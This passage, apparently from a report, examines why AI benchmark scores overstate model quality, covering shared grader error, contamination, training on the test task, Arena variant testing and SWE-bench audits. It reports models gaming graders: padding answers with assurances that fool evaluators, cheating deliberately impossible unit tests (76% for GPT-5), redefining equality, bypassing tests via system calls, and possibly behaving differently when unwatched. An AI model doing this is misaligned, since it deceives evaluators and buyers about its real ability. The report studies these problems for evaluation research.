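The formula assumes that every pair of tests has about the same correlation. Kohli's pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a second method without that assumption gave almost the same answer, 2.16. The assumption could matter more for a set of benchmarks, for example if eight of the ten use one grader and the other two have nothing in common with them. A plain average would then lose much of what those two could add, so the buyer should give them extra weight.

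The shared error does limited harm when a buyer is choosing a model. Picking the best of ten models on one test gives an expected quality of 1.09. Using ten tests that share an error raises this to 1.24, compared with 1.47 if the errors were independent. The extra tests help, but less than half as much as they would with independent errors.

Coaching is worse. Suppose a developer finds a style of answer that the common grader scores more highly, and this raises C by one. All ten scores and their average rise by one, but V doesn't change. A buyer who applies the slope of 0.645 will conclude that quality rose by 0.645. If the developer had instead coached the model for a single test, raising only that test's own error by one, the average would have risen by 0.1, and the buyer might have noticed that one score was out of line with the other nine. Raising C leaves no such sign, because the gaps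 between the ten scores don't change.

### Training against several graders at once

Developers sometimes average several reward models in the hope that their errors will cancel. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that this works if the errors average to zero across the possible reward models. Training against a growing ensemble then approaches the result of training on the true reward, and the expected shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n* with *n* reward models. If the reward models share a bias, training converges just as reliably to the result of training on the biased average. They also show that errors in the reward do much more damage when the developer optimises harder. The gap between training on the true reward and training on the proxy depends on a term that grows exponentially with the size of the error,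 and also grows as the developer relaxes the penalty for moving away from the original model.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared reward models from the same pretraining run with reward models from different runs. For each task and model size, they ran pretraining five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each result five times, which gave 25 reward models with nearly identical accuracy on ordinary data. When they used one reward model to select the highest-scoring of many answers, others from the same pretraining run also overrated that answer, while those from different runs rated it much lower. Two reward models can therefore share a substantial error merely because they started from the same pretrained model.

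Ensembles did help. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, summaries picked by a single large reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of reward models from one pretraining run reached 87.3%, and one from five different runs reached 90%. But some faults remained even with the more varied ensemble. About 8% of the answers in the preference data for a chat assistant were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the assistant's answers were. Summaries also doubled in length. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher ratings to these features, so averaging the ratings could not discourage them.

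The choice of evaluator also affected how bad the problem looked. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their results with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and then with a separate model not trained on those data. The separate model detected more cases where further training had made answers worse.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. They rewarded the model whenever an evaluator judged its solution correct, without showing the evaluator the right answer. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to what training on the true answers achieved. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had started to fill its solutions with assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

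Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators, each from a different model family. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed because the same assurances misled most of the evaluators. Giving a single evaluator the true answer for 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

### Why correlated scores cannot reveal a shared error

A buyer without any true answers cannot detect a shared error just from how strongly the tests correlate across models. In the example, the covariance between two tests is Var(V) + Var(C) = 1.5 and each test has a variance of 2, so their correlation is 0.75. All three figures are the same if V has variance 1.5, there is no shared error, and each separate error still has variance 0.5.

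| Var(V) | Var(C) | Var(eⱼ) | Correlation between two tests | Slope of V on the average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.645 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.968 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

In the last row, every model has the same quality, and the tests measure only their shared error. The tests still agree with each other as closely as in the other two cases.

No analysis of the same scores can tell these cases apart. Means, variances and covariances completely determine a joint normal distribution, and they are the same in all three rows, so the data would look alike however many tests and models were included. Factor analysis would find one strong factor each time, and the analyst would have to choose whether to call it ability or grader bias.

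Researchers report correlations between scores on real benchmarks, so their figures have this limitation. They are the wrong input to the formula for the effective number, which needs the correlation between errors. With 0.75, the formula would give 1.29 for all three rows, which is correct only for the third, where quality doesn't vary. The correct figures are 1.82 for the first row and 10 for the second.

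Optimisation can even lower the correlation between tests that share an error. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains general test-taking skill in a class that sits two tests. Differences in this skill were one reason the same pupils did well on both, and the training reduces those differences. The same could happen with AI developers. If they all prepare equally hard for a common format, C might be exactly 1 for every model. C would then add a point to every score but no longer vary between models, and the correlation between tests would drop from 0.75 to 0.67. The ranking of models would improve because C would no longer favour some over others, but the scores would overstate every model's quality.

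To separate V from C, a buyer needs another measure of quality, Y = V + u, whose error u is unrelated to C. The covariance between Y and any of the tests is then Var(V), which is 1 in the first row of the table, 1.5 in the second and 0 in the third. Y can be noisy, as long as the buyer has enough models to estimate the covariance. Results from a pilot might work, or the judgement of experts who don't know the test scores. An eleventh benchmark with the same grader would not work, even if it covered a very different subject.

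All of these figures depend on a model simpler than real benchmarks. Real scores stop at 100%, so errors cannot be the same size for the strongest models as for average ones. The error may also depend on quality in other ways. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is thickest for the worst candidates. Selecting hard enough on the measure then leads to arbitrarily bad outcomes.

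The assumption that V and C are independent is also doubtful. Rich developers may have both better models and more practice on the tests. If the covariance between V and C were 0.25, the correlation between quality and the average of a very large number of tests would be 0.88, compared with 0.82 under independence. Benchmarks would then rank models more accurately, although the leaders' scores would be the most inflated. If developers instead raised C by diverting effort from V, and the covariance were −0.25, the correlation would fall to 0.75.

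## How scores rise faster than the ability they stand for

A developer can raise a benchmark score in several ways without making the model better at a buyer's work. In the statistical model above, some of these increase the error of a single test, while others increase the error that many tests share, which is harder to notice.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It often happens by accident, because developers train language models on huge crawls of the web, and the web contains benchmark questions and the papers and forum threads that discuss them. A model that has memorised an answer can repeat it without being able to work it out.

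Memorised answers raise a weaker model's score more than a stronger one's, because they only help with questions the model would otherwise have failed. Suppose a model can solve a share *p* of the questions without memorisation and has memorised the answers to a share *c*, spread evenly over easy and hard questions. Its score is then *p* + *c*(1 − *p*). A model that can solve 60% of the questions unaided scores 64% if it has memorised a tenth of the answers, and one that can solve 30% scores 37%. With the same share memorised, a model that can solve 57% scores 61.3%, which puts it ahead of an uncontaminated model that scores 60%.

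Memorised answers mostly inflate scores on a single benchmark, since the answers to a history exam don't help with a coding test. They can inflate scores on several benchmarks when those benchmarks take their questions from the same source.

The usual check for test questions in training data is to search for long runs of words that appear in both. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts, reviews research on the limits of this method. The search misses paraphrased questions and can also miss datasets derived from the benchmark without copying its wording.

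More thorough checks are possible for small amounts of data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, or about five million pairs. The researchers looked for identical passages, then near-duplicates, then tasks with a similar meaning. But checking newly written training tasks can't show what was in the underlying model's pretraining data, which is vastly larger.

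Comparing texts by meaning also makes it harder to decide what counts as a leak. A mathematics problem with the names and numbers changed is obviously a copy, but a textbook chapter on the method needed to solve it might help the model nearly as much without being a copy.

Outsiders find it even harder to tell what a model has trained on, because most developers don't publish their training data. Outsiders can write new questions and see whether the score falls, but it will also fall if the new questions are harder. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call such detection notoriously difficult and say that existing methods succeed only partly.

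A model with web access can look up test answers it hasn't memorised. Reiter, in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, describes an experiment in which researchers blocked access to Hugging Face, a model and dataset sharing site where some of the test data was stored. Some models' performance on question-answering benchmarks fell by 15%. Evaluators used to avoid contamination by writing questions after a model's training had ended, but this no longer works if the questions are online and the model can search for them.

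### Training on the test task

A developer can prepare a model for MMLU without using any of its questions, by training the model on thousands of other multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task, and they don't consider it cheating. Some developers include question-and-answer material in pretraining. Others try several mixtures of training data and keep the one that scores best on benchmarks, which can have the same effect even if nobody intends it.

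Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training language models for the test task to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organisers let everyone do it rather than ban it. The researchers propose a similar approach for language models, giving every model the same training for the task before comparing them.

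They tried this on 56 base models, meaning models that have been through pretraining but haven't yet learned to follow instructions. The models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers divided them at November 2023, since developers' technical reports began to mention relevant training practices at about that time, and fitted this equation to the scores:

*A* = α max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*

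Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computation used in pretraining, *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, and *c* is the computation at which models start to beat guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of a newer model over an older one that used the same computation. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

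Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material for each test. The material for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only slightly, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had similar practice.

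To test whether heavy fine-tuning was hiding real differences between models, the researchers took only older models and fine-tuned a copy of each on the practice material. The copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to newer models' lead over older ones. When both groups then received the same further training, the difference disappeared. Practice alone can therefore produce a gap of this size. This is strong evidence that the newer models' developers also trained on such material, but not proof, since most of them keep their data secret.

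The most revealing experiment, by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, changed only the format of the questions. Evaluators normally score ARC, which tests school science, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense, without showing the model the list of options. They check which option the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The researchers also presented both tests as multiple choice, and scored MMLU in both ways.

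| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, options not listed | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, multiple choice after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 6.8 points | 0.5 points |

The questions are the same in every column, so a model that had memorised the content should have had an advantage in both formats. The newer models were ahead only in multiple choice, so they were apparently better at picking a letter from a list without knowing more about science. This is a shared error of the kind described in the last section, because skill at multiple choice raises a model's score on every multiple-choice test, including tests written after its training.

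Differences in training also distort comparisons between developers. On the original scores, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. After equal training, none of the three families was better than the others for a given amount of computation. The apparent improvement since November 2023 in performance for a given amount of computation also shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

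These results are consistent with models continuing to improve. The equation holds computation constant, and models trained with more of it still did better after the adjustment. Some newer models also took much less computation to run. Llama 3 8B, for example, roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which used similar computation in training but has almost nine times as many parameters.

Whether practice inflates a score also depends on the quality the score is meant to measure. Few office jobs involve answering multiple-choice questions, so practice at them probably does little to make a model better at office work. But users may want a model that can solve mathematics problems step by step, in which case the 19 points on GSM8K were partly a real improvement in the product.

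The same question came up with reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) looked at fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. The developers of these versions reported an average gain of 27% over the base model.

Wang and Heckel wanted to equalise models' preparation for a benchmark, but the results of fine-tuning depended on the training data. When they fine-tuned a smaller model on different collections of mathematics problems, its accuracy on one test varied by more than 16%. They therefore used reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself. The model first practises on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the expected format. It then practises on the other questions without seeing their answers, and is rewarded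 when its answer matches the majority of its own attempts.

After this training on the test questions, without the answers, the lead of the fine-tuned models almost vanished. Training on test questions may amount to contamination even without the answers, so Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of a test and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same. One fine-tuned model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its advantage throughout. It had learned from the outputs of a much stronger model, which suggests that some kinds of fine-tuning teach more than familiarity with the test.

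### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the time, while one with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of the time.

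*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers tested many private variants of their models on the site before choosing one to release. The researchers collected votes from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They traced 27 variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 to Google, but none to academic laboratories. Models sometimes answer this question wrongly, so the counts are approximate. The paper discloses that many of the researchers, including the lead authors, worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the same leaderboard.

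In a separate dispute over Meta's public Llama 4 entry, the site's operators said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the version that Meta had released for download.

Choosing the best of many variants inflates the winner's score, just as choosing the best of ten models did in the last section. The size of this effect depends on how much the variants' scores differ. Singh and colleagues simulated it and give two figures that are hard to reconcile. In their summary of the findings, they report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, but in their fuller account they report about 50 points for twenty. The highest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of 65 points among the variants' scores.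 A gain of 50 points from twenty variants requires a standard deviation of only 27 points.

Arena replied that the simulation's spread was arbitrary and that its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It added that even this gain disappears as new votes come in.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Singh and colleagues calculate that a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. If a developer submitted 50 identical variants, the highest score would be about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high, which is close to Arena's figure of 11.

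Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena mainly about variants that differ in quality. For 50 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, Singh and colleagues expect a gain of about 56 points. Luck would account for only about 9% of that gain, since the variance due to luck is 6.3² = 40 and the variance due to real differences is 20² = 400. The rest would reflect how much voters like each variant. Arena regards this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

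This is a reasonable reply if voters like the same things as the people who will use the model. But voters may prefer a friendly tone or a longer answer, and a developer that chooses among 27 variants by their votes will also select for these preferences. New votes won't correct the score, because the new voters will probably have the same tastes. A rival that submits only one variant is also at a disadvantage, even if its models are better on average.

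Singh and colleagues also ran tests on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena objected that the difference between the identical copies was within the margin of error, which was about 20 points either way for each score. That is true, but a developer allowed to keep the higher-scoring of two identical copies can still gain four places at its competitors' expense without improving its model.

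Private testing also gives developers more of the visitors' requests to learn from. Arena receives requests every day, but many resemble earlier ones, which makes it easier to prepare for. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To see how much Arena data could help, they trained three versions of a model with the same budget but different proportions of that data. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, which uses a language model to judge responses to a fixed set of 500 requests from the site.

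| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

This is another case of training on the test task, and the improvement did not carry over to MMLU. Arena objected that ArenaHard involves no human votes and so shows little about the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had cited a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the site's human rankings. But a correlation among models not trained for ArenaHard might not hold for a model that was, so Arena's objection has some force.

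The operators have since changed their rules. LMArena (2025) said it would label a model's score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and would remove the label after 2,000 new votes. It also promised a public list of retired models. By April 2026 the label had been renamed "preliminary" and applied to every model that had been tested anonymously, until enough new votes arrived. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), if a model's score appears before its public release, the developer must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

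Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish every result, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer could test, for instance to three at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the rules, still allows several private variants and gives their results only to the developer. So although the new rules deal well with luck and swapped models, developers can still choose variants that suit voters' tastes.

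### Tuning the software around the model

Many newer benchmarks test agents, which consist of a model and a scaffold. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and decides what happens when an attempt fails. Suppose a model solves 40% of a benchmark's tasks at the first attempt. If attempts succeed or fail independently, a scaffold that allows three attempts and can recognise a correct one would raise the score to 1 − 0.6³ = 78% without improving the model.

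A buyer who uses the same scaffold gets the whole improvement and pays for up to three attempts, so the higher score doesn't mislead them. It does mislead buyers who use the model with different software, or whose work offers no way to recognise a correct attempt. The score is also misleading if the developer has adapted the scaffold to details of the benchmark, such as its time limits or file layout, because such tuning usually affects only that one test.

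A published scoring rule gives developers something else to tune for. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines three benchmarks that test how well agents can make existing programs run faster. All the public entries it covers used the same scaffold, OpenHands, with different models. Two of the benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency, shared eight entries but ranked 9 of the 28 possible pairs differently.

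Part of the disagreement came from SWE-fficiency's scoring rule, which gives far more weight to tasks on which an agent does badly. An entry's worst ten tasks, out of 498, accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its score. When Chen and colleagues limited the penalty for bad results, six of the eight entries changed rank. A developer who had studied the rule could therefore raise a score more by avoiding a few very bad results than by making most of the programs faster.

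The third benchmark, SWE-Perf, has a more basic problem. When Chen and colleagues reran its 140 official solutions three times on each of four types of machine, only 11 met the benchmark's own standard for a real improvement every time. The median change in running time was 0.03%, so on many tasks an agent could be rewarded because of small variations in timing rather than a real improvement.

### Answers that satisfy the grader

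A model can also pass a test by exploiting the grader. Coding benchmarks usually grade an answer by running unit tests, short programs that check whether the code gives the right output. Reiter describes research in which models used system calls to bypass these tests.

ImpossibleBench, a benchmark Reiter describes, makes this behaviour easy to count. Its unit tests are deliberately wrong. For example, a test may require a function to return both 4 and 5 when given the number 2. No legitimate program can do that, so every pass is an exploit. GPT-5, released in 2025, cheated most often, in 76% of cases. Some models redefined the equality sign so that every comparison came out true.

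The experiment shows that an able model may look for another way to pass when honest attempts fail. GPT-5's 76% cheating rate does not apply to ordinary coding tasks, where writing correct code is possible and often the easiest way to pass. Evaluators should therefore worry most about hard benchmarks, where honest attempts often fail and a high score is most impressive.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, audited several well-known agent benchmarks and found that a program could get high scores on them without doing the tasks. The audit does not show how often models do this without being asked to.

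How many tests this affects depends on what a model has learned to do. A trick that exploits a bug in one grader helps only on tests that use that grader. A general tendency to find out what the grader rewards is a shared error, because it could raise the model's score on any test whose grader it can inspect or guess at. Such a model may also behave differently when it thinks nobody is grading it, which overlaps with evaluation awareness. Grading errors can also lower scores, and audits of the coding benchmark SWE-bench found tests that rejected correct solutions.

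### What fresh test sets found

In theory, a benchmark score can be inflated even if the test never leaks. *BAITBENCH* mentions an attack that climbed a public leaderboard by exploiting the scores the leaderboard gave out. In a simple version, the attacker submits sets of random answers to a test of 10,000 true-or-false questions and keeps only the sets that score above 50%. These sets are right about 50.4% of the time on average. After collecting 1,000 of them, the attacker submits the majority answer to each question and scores about 60%, without having read any of the questions.

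Researchers had reused ImageNet's test images for years, so there was good reason to fear that something similar had happened by accident. The new test set that Recht and colleagues built in 2019, described earlier, made it possible to check. Models were less accurate on it, but their ranking hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues found that a gain of one point on the old test went with a gain of more than one point on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the latest models would have had the most inflated scores, and their advantage would have shrunk on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder and that reuse of the old test set had not caused the drop in scores.

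Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied the same question on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Competitors can submit entries many times and see their scores on one part of the test data. The organisers use a separate part only once, to decide the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two sets of results in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Although the random-answer attack can raise scores, people trying to build a good model don't submit random answers.

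ImageNet rankings also largely agreed with those on other image classification benchmarks. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) cites studies that found the same for object recognition.

This is the best evidence that competition over a shared benchmark can produce real progress, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. In these image and Kaggle contests, competitors generally trained on the same examples, from the same source as the test, so they were all about equally well prepared for it. Language model developers, by contrast, choose their own training data and usually keep it secret.

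### Whether rankings survive unequal preparation

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote both the study of training on the test task and the one by Zhang and colleagues, thinks benchmarks can rank models well even when they measure the models' performance poorly. Quanta Magazine reports that he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He argues that a benchmark can break many rules of good measurement and still guide progress, as long as a better model usually gets a better score.

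Training on the test task seems to threaten comparisons between models, as Hardt acknowledges, because developers prepare their models for the task to different degrees. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these differences were enough to make one family of models look better than another that was just as good for the amount of computation used to train it.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on rankings directly, using 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They compared the rankings from each pair of benchmarks using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When they tested the models as they were, the average τ was 0.52, which means two benchmarks typically put about 76% of model pairs in the same order. Even two mathematics benchmarks agreed only about this much.

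They then fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training questions before testing it. Average τ rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks on average ranked about 88% of model pairs in the same order. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a benchmark of factual questions, had looked like an outlier, with an average τ of 0.23 against the others, but this rose to 0.74 once the models were equally prepared. The rankings had apparently disagreed mainly because some models were better prepared for some tests. Wang and Heckel used their own method and saw a similar improvement in agreement between two mathematics benchmarks.

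So Hardt's view holds in a modified form. Benchmarks can still rank language models consistently, but only once every model has had the same preparation, and they then rank models by how good each can become. A company needs this ranking if it plans to fine-tune a model for its own work. A company that intends to use a model as it comes should care more about the original scores, because it benefits from a model that is better prepared for its type of task, however the model got that preparation. Zhang and colleagues agree that ordinary testing remains useful for this purpose.

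An agreement of 0.76 between benchmarks doesn't prove that they are right, as the last section showed, and most of these 24 use multiple choice. The models also range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which raises the agreement because almost any sensible test would rank the largest above the smallest. Buyers more often choose between a few leading models of similar ability, and differences in preparation are more likely to decide how those rank.

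Equal preparation is also hardest to arrange for those models. Researchers can fine-tune an open model however they like, but for a closed one they depend on the access its developer sells. To compare the leading models in this way, a regulator would probably need every developer to apply the same training to its own model and let someone check.

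## Coding benchmarks and what maintainers would accept

SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, has had most of these problems in about three years. Researchers released it in 2023, and developers soon routinely reported their scores on it when they launched new models. OpenAI helped produce a cleaner version in 2024. In February 2026 it advised other developers to stop reporting scores on that version, and later that year it withdrew its support for the replacement too.

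The original SWE-bench tasks come from twelve open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. When someone reports a fault, a programmer can propose a change to the code (a patch) in a pull request. The project's maintainers review the patch and merge it if they are satisfied. Each task is based on a fault that was fixed this way. The model receives the original report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own patch.

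The grader comes from the same pull request. Programmers usually add tests along with a fix, and some of these fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The model isn't shown the tests, and its patch has to pass them without breaking any that worked before.

This is an easy way to get realistic tasks, but the programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of a fault in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, where the code ignored a setting that users could change. The tests require a warning with the exact wording that the programmers agreed on in the pull request discussion, which the model can't read.

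To deal with such cases, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators had 93 developers check 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious complaint from any one of them removed it. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks in total, and the 500 in SWE-bench Verified come from the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the increase may have come from easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible ones.

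SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow part of a programmer's work. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the tasks within an hour, and that nearly half the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django. They still considered the benchmark one of the best public tests of coding agents.

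### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the benchmark were responsible. The company selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

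Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests that required details of the original fix, and these made up most of the flawed tasks. One, from the project pylint, fails any patch without a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't name. Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for things the description never mentioned. In one case, the original pull request had fixed three faults but the description covered only one, so models fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

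The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks chosen for their difficulty, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. The 362 tasks that OpenAI did not review may include more flawed ones, but o3 solved those 362 consistently, so few of them probably have tests that reject correct patches. Tests that are too easy to pass would be most common among these tasks, and an audit that starts from a model's failures is unlikely to find them.

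Brand and Denain had earlier put the share of invalid tasks at 5–10%. They examined 40 of the tasks that none of the five leading entries had solved and judged 14 invalid, a lower proportion than OpenAI's reviewers found. Neither estimate is exact, because how much a good engineer should infer from a project's conventions is partly a matter of opinion. If OpenAI's estimate is about right, a model with no information about the original fixes is unlikely to score much above 84%.

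Some models had information that the task descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from three laboratories about every task, over 15 turns. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix when given a snippet of the task description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both a problem and its solution when given only the task's identification code. GPT-5 had the official fixes and might have revealed parts of them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but no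 rate, so its results don't show how many of the 500 fixes each model had memorised.

The points models lose to unfair tests don't cancel out the points they gain from memorised fixes. If two models each solve 90% of the fair tasks, which make up 84% of the benchmark, both should score about 76%. If one of them has also memorised the fixes for half of the unfair tasks, it scores about 84%, and its whole lead comes from memorisation. Removing the unfair tests would remove most of the advantage of having seen the answers.

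OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI still runs the benchmark but now labels it "Flawed". According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch's version uses the 484 tasks that run reliably on its machines and deletes each project's later history so that a model can't look up the fix.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark built by Scale AI. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes it as harder and broader than Verified, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. When OpenAI questioned models about these tasks, it found some contamination, but no model could reproduce a complete fix.

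The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher figure is Claude Fable 5's score at its launch in June 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. After mid-June, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in which it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew the recommendation.

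In the second audit, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Both percentages are shares of the whole benchmark, so the comparable figure for Verified is 16.4%, not 59.4%.

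OpenAI found four kinds of flaw, three of which lower scores: tests that are too strict, descriptions that leave out requirements, and descriptions that mislead. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose description asked for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. The fourth kind, tests that check too little, raises scores by letting incomplete fixes through. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents did in 4.1%.

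That leaves 23–25% of the tasks with flaws that mainly lower scores. A separate audit of the whole benchmark, included in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, estimated that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This agreement is useful because OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting the test. Its GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6%, more than 20 points behind Claude Fable 5.

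If correct patches always failed on those tasks, a model that solved every other task would score about 75–77%, but the best model scored 80.3%. Some of its passes must have come from tasks with unfair tests, unless the auditors were too harsh. A model can pass such a test by guessing, remembering or finding what it requires. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied the correct fix from the project's stored history.

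When DeepSWE replaced that one test, GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. Both scores depend on the agent software as well as the model. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests.

### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

A patch can pass fair tests and still be one no maintainer would want. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often this happens. It recruited four maintainers of projects in Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks, nearly a fifth of them all. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

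The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, much as they would in their normal work. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI, though they could sometimes have guessed from the style. METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes for these faults. The projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure to adjust for how strict and inconsistent reviewers are. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. METR counted any patch that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the models' test scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment.

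Those two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks, and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The human figure of 68% comes from only 47 patches, with a standard error of about 7 points that METR's published uncertainty leaves out. If the true figure were 55%, the adjusted gap would be about 16 points, and if it were 81%, about 30. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than the published uncertainty suggests, but sampling error in the human figure can't account for the whole gap.

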